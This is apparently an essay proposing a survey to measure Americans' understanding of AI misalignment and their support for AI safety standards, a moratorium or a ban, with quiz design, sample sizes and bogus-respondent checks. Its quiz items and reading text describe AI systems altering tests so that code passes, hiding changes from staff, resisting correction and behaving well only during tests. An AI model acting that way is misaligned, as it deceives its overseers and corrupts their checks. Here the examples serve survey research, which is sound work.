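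The Quinnipiac University Poll describes its later survey as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so it was well timed to detect a change in opinion. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives had not risen since March, though it had risen by 11 points in the year before that, when misalignment was much less in the news. But the question wasn't about policy or catastrophe, and a person could be horrified by the Hugging Face attack and still expect AI to help with homework and medical questions.

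*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports that support for regulation rose six points over ten months, though some of that increase could have come before the summer. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be at least ±4 points, so the true rise could have been small. The AI Policy Institute had already recorded a rise from 48% to 63% in support for a ban over no regulation before the alarms began, which makes it harder to credit the alarms with the trend.

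AI's importance as an issue follows the news more closely. Navigator Research reports that the share of Americans who put it among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in early October. The warnings seem a likely cause, but they weren't the only AI news. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, and candidates were campaigning for the midterm elections. Some people may also have been thinking of layoffs or data centers.

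A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes because there is no similar group of Americans who missed the news. Comparing people who had heard of the Hugging Face attack with people who hadn't would not separate them either, since people who follow AI news already differed from the rest before the attack.

National totals can also hide a large effect on the people who did learn something. The change in the total is

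change in total = share of people who learned × average effect on them

If 20% of adults learned about misalignment and their support for regulation rose by 15 points, national support would rise by 3 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in most polls. Support among that 20% would have had to rise by 30 points to account for all of Navigator's six-point rise. Neither Quinnipiac nor Navigator reported how many people had learned what misalignment is, so we can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

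People could also have drawn different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. One person might conclude that AI companies need binding rules on containment and outside inspections. Another might conclude that no rule will contain systems like these and that companies should stop building them. A third might see it as an ordinary case of hacking and blame OpenAI's managers. All three could tell a pollster that they want more regulation.

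## What would a better survey have to measure?

To tell those three people apart, a pollster would have to learn what each of them knew about misalignment, what worried them about AI, and which policy they would choose if they could have only one. Existing surveys cover parts of this. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between standards and a ban but did not ask about knowledge or jobs. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk and trust but did not ask about mandatory standards.

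The proposed questionnaire below would cover all of it in one survey. Nobody has tested the wording, so a pollster should first try it on a small group and ask them what they thought each question meant.

| Step | What respondents would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Describe in their own words how AI could cause serious harm |
| 2 | Say how much they have heard about misalignment, mark the terms they recognize, and take a four-question quiz |
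| 3 | Rate five worries about AI |
| 4 | Read a short text, either about misalignment or about another AI subject |
| 5 | Read whether the law would protect jobs, then rate and rank the policies |
| 6 | Answer questions that check what they understood and believe |
| 7 | Answer the policy questions again about six weeks later |

The open-ended question comes first because later questions contain possible answers to it. The knowledge questions come before the reading because the reading could change how much people think they already knew. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about prior exposure only after an hour-long talk, which could have had that effect.

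The quiz might make people think harder about AI than they normally would. Everyone takes it, so it can't explain a difference between the two reading groups, but it could make the overall percentages less representative of the public. A separate random group could skip steps 1 to 4 and go straight to the policies, which would show how large this effect is.

### Who knows what misalignment is?

The proposed open question is:

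> In your own words, how could an advanced AI system end up causing serious harm? If nothing comes to mind, please say so.

Two readers would score each answer separately, without seeing the person's other answers:

- 0 for no relevant answer
- 1 for harm that involves only misuse, malfunction or lost jobs
- 2 for a system that acts against its makers' wishes, with no reason given
- 3 for the same answer with a reason, such as training that rewarded the wrong thing

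They would then measure their agreement with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Reviewers can agree well on open answers. Two reviewers who sorted 300 of them for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study (Mercer, 2026), had an alpha of 0.85. An open question identifies people who think of misalignment without help and can explain it, but it misses people who understand misalignment and mention jobs first. A low score therefore does not prove ignorance.

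The self-rating would be:

> Before today, how much had you heard or read about the idea that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend? Nothing at all, a little, a moderate amount, or a great deal?

This adapts the question Kestin and Soares used, but drops their top answer, "expert level", because it mixes exposure with skill. Dreksler and colleagues put hearing about AI, using it and working on it into one list. That is reasonable for describing a sample, but someone can use a chatbot all day without having heard of misalignment, so use needs its own question. The self-rating measures how informed people feel, which matters because it may affect how confidently they answer. The studies Verí pooled suggest that it can't replace a test.

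#### Real terms and invented ones

A list of terms is quicker than a test, but people claim to know things they don't. Psychologists deal with this by adding invented terms. The proposed list has six real terms (AI alignment, AI kill switch, reward hacking, AI scheming, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence) and three invented ones (gradient custody, recursive tethering, lattice obedience). Respondents would rate each on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", since Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* notes that five points give more detail than a yes or no.

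The real terms need to range from easy to hard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with different final goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding shutdown. If every real term were that obscure, the public would correctly recognize almost none of them. The invented terms must also sound plausible. *Detailed Methods for Study 2* describes a workplace version of such a list, for which judges first rated every candidate term from "definitely seems fake" to "definitely seems real."

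Each person gets two scores, as *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* explains. Accuracy is high when people recognize real terms and reject invented ones. Bias is high when they claim to know terms of both kinds. If *H* is the share of real terms a person claims to know and *F* the share of invented ones, then

accuracy = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Shares of 0% and 100% have no position on the curve, so researchers usually add half a claim to each count and one term to each total. Two people who claim to know the same number of real terms can then get very different scores:

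| Respondent | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1.94 | −0.18 |
| Boastful | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | −0.36 | 0.97 |

The pollster can warn respondents that some terms are invented, which is fairer to them. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) found that its bias score remained valid after such a warning. With only three invented terms, though, individual scores are rough and group averages are more reliable.

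#### A quiz with misuse and malfunction in it

People who recognize a term may still not understand it. A quiz could test whether they can tell misalignment from other dangers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), offers distinctions the quiz could use. It separates misuse and misalignment from mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing that it will.

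A better survey could ask people to classify three events. In the first, a man asks a chatbot to help him break into a water company's computers, and it does. In the second, an AI system running a power grid overloads a line and causes a blackout because it has no information that the line needs repair. In the third, a company asks its AI system to fix a faulty program, but the system instead alters the tests so that the program passes, and hides the change. For each event, respondents would choose the best description from four options: a person used the AI to do harm, the AI made a mistake, the AI knowingly did something its makers did not want, or not sure. The survey could also ask why an AI system might pursue a goal its makers did not choose. The options would be that a programmer typed in the wrong rule, that training rewarded results the system could get in unwanted ways, that the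 system became conscious, that someone hacked it, or "not sure".

The power-grid example comes from Shah and colleagues. The correct answers are misuse, mistake, misalignment and training. A respondent would count as familiar with misalignment only after getting all four right. Someone guessing at random, and never choosing "not sure", would manage that about once in 108 tries:

(1/3)³ × 1/4 = 1/108

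People who always assume the worst about AI would get only one of the three events right.

Experts should check the answers before anyone uses the quiz. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, wrote 24 scenarios about AI failures and had eight specialists judge which failure each one illustrated. The team then reclassified two scenarios and accepted more than one answer for four others. When 960 Americans took the resulting survey, most were aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but many were unaware of those that began with developers' choices. If the same is true here, respondents will find the question about the blackout easier than the one about training.

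### Which worry is behind the answer?

Job worry can make fear of losing control look more influential than it is, so each worry needs its own question. Respondents would rate each of these from 0 (not worried at all) to 10 (extremely worried), in random order:

> - AI will leave many people in this country without work.
> - AI will leave me, or someone I depend on, without work.
> - People will use AI to hurt others, for example with cyberattacks or new weapons.
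> - AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, and people will be unable to stop them.
> - AI companies will put profit ahead of the public's safety.

Some people will answer 10 to everything, so the survey would also ask respondents to choose the statement that worries them most. This would give at least a rough ranking.

Ratings can show which worries go with which policies, but not what would happen if a worry went away. A random scenario gets closer to that. Before the policy questions, half the sample would read one of these sentences and half the other:

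> Suppose Congress had passed a law that paid workers their full wages if AI replaced them, until they found a similar job.

> Suppose Congress had passed no law to help workers if AI replaced them.

Both sentences mention jobs, so mentioning them can't explain a difference between the groups. If 30% put a moratorium or a ban first without the protection and 21% did with it, then 9 of the 30 points would depend on whether workers had it. If the shares were the same, jobs might not be the reason, or people might not trust Congress to keep paying. Asking whether they expected the law to work would help separate these explanations. Even a trusted guarantee would cover only wages, and some people fear losing the work itself.

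### Three policies in 46 words each

The institute's poll named dangers in its description of standards but not in its description of the ban. In the proposed wording, every policy description has the same four parts and the same length. Respondents would first read that "this AI" means AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.

| | Mandatory standards | Conditional moratorium | Permanent ban |
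|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Companies could keep developing this AI but would have to follow safety rules set by law. | Companies would have to stop developing this AI until independent scientists agreed that it was safe. | Companies would have to stop developing this AI, and the law would never let them restart. |
| Aim | The aim is to prevent disasters while letting development continue. | The aim is to prevent disasters by demanding proof first. | The aim is to prevent disasters by never taking chances. |
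| Cost | The rules might fail, and benefits such as new medicines could arrive later. | Rivals abroad might continue, and benefits such as new medicines could wait decades. | Rivals abroad might continue, and benefits such as new medicines could be lost. |
| End | The rules would have no end date. | The halt would end with that agreement. | The ban would have no end date. |

All three policies apply to the same kind of AI, so that objections to the length of a halt don't get mixed up with objections to its breadth. But the results would not apply to a halt on all AI more powerful than today's systems. A later survey could change the definition of "this AI" for a random half of the sample and keep the rest of the wording the same.

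A survey can describe both policies at equal length and still favor one. "The rules might fail" is a mild way to describe a disaster, and "could wait decades" is a guess. Supporters of each policy should review the draft wording and say what they would change.

Respondents would say whether they support or oppose each policy separately, with "not sure" as an option. They would then rank all three policies together with "no new law". Each person's ranking would show which option they prefer in all six possible pairs, so researchers would not have to estimate how many people switched between questions. The support-or-oppose answers would still be useful because they show which of the lower-ranked policies people could accept.

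A better survey would list the policies in a random order for each respondent. Mercer compared answers to 13 questions with randomly ordered options and found that an option gained about 7 points, on average, from being near the top of the list.

### Teaching half the sample

To test what knowledge of misalignment does, a random half would read an account like this one, of about 100 words:

> Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results. Sometimes a system learns to get the reward in a way its developers did not want, such as cheating on a task and hiding it. Some researchers fear that a far more capable system could pursue its own goals and resist correction. They doubt safety rules would catch the problem in time, because the system might behave well only during tests. Other researchers expect developers to find and fix such problems as systems improve. They think laws requiring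 tests, monitoring and outside inspections would keep the danger small. Researchers have not settled this disagreement.

The other half would read a text of the same length on a different AI subject, such as weather forecasting. Reading anything about AI may shift people's answers, so a group that read nothing would be a poor comparison. Field used this approach with the AI experts, giving some of them a news article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk.

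The account could push some readers toward a moratorium and others toward standards, leaving the average unchanged. To detect that, researchers would ask everyone two more questions after the policy questions: how likely a worldwide catastrophe from AI is in the next 50 years if Congress passes no new laws (*p* in the earlier formula), and how much of that danger safety rules would remove (*e*). If readers' policy choices followed their answers on *e*, their disagreement about how well standards work would matter more to those choices than their fear of AI.

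#### Checking that people understood

Everyone, including people who read about the weather, would then classify a new event:

> A hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system takes patients who still need treatment off the list and hides this from the staff.

It would be tempting to drop the readers who got this wrong. But those who remained would be the more attentive or better educated ones, and the comparison would no longer be random. The better method is to keep everyone and compare the whole of each group. If we assume that the text affects policy views only by improving understanding, the effect on the people who learned something is

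effect on learners = change in policy choice / change in understanding

Suppose the text raised the share who understood from 15% to 55%, and the share who preferred a moratorium to standards by 4 points. If the text changed preferences only by improving understanding, the effect on those who learned would be 4 / 0.40, or 10 points. That assumption may well be wrong, since a reader could become frightened without understanding much. The 4-point difference doesn't depend on the assumption, so any report of the results should give it first.

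The second interview, about six weeks later, would show whether the effect lasted. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects of reading about job losses had disappeared after about two months. The second interview would also help identify non-attitudes. If there was no major AI news between the interviews and many people who had read only about the weather still changed their ranking, their first ranking was probably not a firm view.

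### The analysis model

Let *Y* be 1 for people who rank the moratorium above standards and 0 for everyone else. The proposed model is

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*K* + *b*₃(*R* × *K*) + *b*₄*P* + *b*₅*J* + *b*₆*M* + *b*₇*L* + *b*₈*D* + background + error

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Read about misalignment (+½) or about the weather (−½) |
| *K* | Familiar with misalignment at the start (1) or not (0), minus the share of the sample that was familiar |
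| *P* | Read that the law protects jobs (+½) or does not (−½) |
| *J*, *M*, *L*, *D* | Worry about jobs, misuse and loss of control, and distrust of AI companies |
| Background | Age, gender, education, party and use of AI |

The most important number is *b*₁, the average effect of reading about misalignment. If it were 0.06, the text would have raised the share who prefer a moratorium to standards by 6 points. The number *b*₃ is the effect on people already familiar with misalignment minus the effect on newcomers. The text would probably change familiar people's preferences less, since they have less to learn. The number *b*₄ is the effect of protecting jobs.

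A computer assigns *R* and *P* at random, so *b*₁ and *b*₄ measure causal effects. The coefficients for the worries show only associations, such as whether, among people equally worried about jobs, those who fear losing control more are more likely to want a moratorium. The analysis must use the worries people reported in step 3, before the reading. If the text made people more afraid of losing control, holding that fear constant would hide part of the text's effect.

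Researchers can use the same model to explain support for each policy. Bullock and colleagues jointly estimated their equations for slowing AI down and for banning it, because omitted factors are likely to affect both. Background characteristics alone explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in respondents' answers, and adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%. Splitting perceived risk into separate worries would show which of them contributes most to that increase.

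### How many people would it take?

The poll with 1,007 likely voters would be too small. If 15% of them were familiar with misalignment, that group would have about 151 people, and the margin of error on a result near 50% would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 151) ≈ 8 points

With the design effect of 1.85 implied by the institute's stated margin, the margin of error would be about 11 points. If the result were 50%, the true figure could be anywhere from 39% to 61%.

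Comparing two groups takes more people than describing one. Suppose that 66% of one group prefer standards to a moratorium and 56% of the other do. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.10² ≈ 370

That makes 740 people in all, or about 1,370 with the design effect.

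Finding out whether the text affects some people more than others is much harder. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The effect of a text is the difference between two averages, each from half the sample. A difference between two effects involves four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is twice as large. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a pollster needs four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

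Suppose the text moves the half of the sample that worries a lot about jobs by 15 points and the other half by 5. The average effect and the difference between the halves are then both 10 points. Detecting that difference takes about 4 × 740 = 2,960 people. If the difference were only 5 points, it would take 16 times the original 740, or nearly 12,000.

| What the survey should detect | People needed | With a design effect of 1.85 |
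|---|---|---|
| Views of the familiar 15%, to within 5 points | 2,560 | 4,740 |
| A 10-point effect of the text | 740 | 1,370 |
| A 10-point gap between the familiar 15% and everyone else | 1,500 | 2,770 |
| A 10-point difference in the text's effect between equal halves | 2,960 | 5,480 |
| The same difference between the familiar 15% and everyone else | 5,800 | 10,700 |

These totals depend on the pattern a researcher expects, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains. If the text moved half the sample by 20 points and the other half not at all, the difference between the halves would be twice the average effect, and 740 people would again be enough before adjusting for the design effect.

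A sample of about 5,500 would be a sensible compromise. It could detect the effects of the text and of protecting jobs, as well as a large difference between people who worry a lot about jobs and those who worry little. Everyone takes part in both experiments, so the job scenario doesn't require extra people. The sample would be too small to show much about whether the text's effect depends on familiarity. When a sample is too small, a statistically significant result is also likely to be exaggerated. In Gelman's example, a study with 80% power for an average effect has only 10% power for a difference half that size, and statistically significant estimates of that difference overstate it more than threefold.

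Some respondents won't return for the second interview. If half don't, the pollster must start with twice as many to measure lasting effects as precisely as if everyone had returned. This would be expensive but possible, since Battiston and colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people, as did Lundgren and Tallberg.

### Careless, bogus and automated answers

Volunteers in opt-in panels earn small rewards for each survey, so some rush through without reading the questions. In November 2024, Mercer tested how common this was among 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent said yes to at least one of four trap questions.

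These respondents barely affect a large majority, but they can ruin an estimate of a rare view. Suppose 10% of a sample claim to know every term on a list, while 3% of the rest really have heard of instrumental convergence. The poll will show

10% + 0.90 × 3% = 12.7%

Nearly four-fifths of the people who appear to know the term would be bogus respondents. Polls on more serious subjects have had the same problem. A December 2023 opt-in poll made headlines by reporting that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center questioned the finding because implausible answers to questions about rare attitudes were much less common in probability-based surveys. In an earlier Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, WPXI reported.

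Invented terms help to correct this. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) uses an extra question with a known answer to estimate how many people aren't paying attention, then adjusts the answers to a sensitive question. The same idea works here because nobody can truly know an invented term. If 25% claim to know a real term and 10% claim an invented one, a rough estimate of true recognition is

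(25% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) ≈ 17%

This assumes that everyone who claims the invented term would have claimed the real one as well.

Trap questions also help. In Mercer's study, removing the people who failed them cut the average advantage of options near the top of a list from 7 points to 3. Matching respondents to voter records made the problem worse, mainly because it removed many careful people who didn't want to give their names and addresses. In the proposed survey, the trap questions should come before the reading so the text can't affect who fails them.

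Random assignment protects the experiment from some of this, because both reading groups should contain about the same share of careless people. But people who ignore the text can't learn from it, so they reduce the measured effect. If 18% of the sample ignored the text, a 10-point effect would be measured as 8.2 points, and detecting it would take about 50% more people.

AI agents that fill in surveys are a particular threat to a knowledge test. They could recognize the real terms and reject the invented ones, so they would be mistaken for informed members of the public. If 5% of a sample were agents and 10% of the human respondents were familiar with misalignment, about a third of the "familiar" group would be agents.

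Estimates of how common these agents are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's MTurk, but in 1% or fewer on the other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, and some of those who failed may have been people using a chatbot for help. Both found large differences between platforms, so the choice of panel strongly affects how exposed a survey is to this problem.

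Ideally, the whole survey would use a probability panel. If that cost too much, a pollster could run the experiment on a good opt-in panel and ask a smaller probability sample the knowledge and policy questions. The pollster could then use the probability sample to estimate how many people are familiar with misalignment, and the opt-in panel to estimate how the text affects people's answers.

### What would remain unknown?

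Even a well-run version of this survey could not predict how people would vote. Voters choose between candidates who each have a party and positions on many other issues, and someone who wants a moratorium may care more about rent. People don't even report their past voting accurately. In Mercer's study, 84% of those who said they were registered also said they had voted in 2024, while a better estimate is about 77%. Their predictions about a future election are unlikely to be more reliable.

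The experiment would measure the effect of one short text read alone. In a real campaign, people would hear the arguments for months from politicians they like and dislike, which could divide views on a moratorium by party in a way that a neutral text would not. An actual disaster might change opinion more than any explanation. The effect could also differ for people who seek out information about misalignment, since participants in the experiment would not have asked for the text.

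The survey also could not settle which policy is safer. If readers moved toward a moratorium, that would be evidence about what people want after hearing both sides. Whether standards can contain a misaligned system depends on how such systems behave and how well inspectors can test them.
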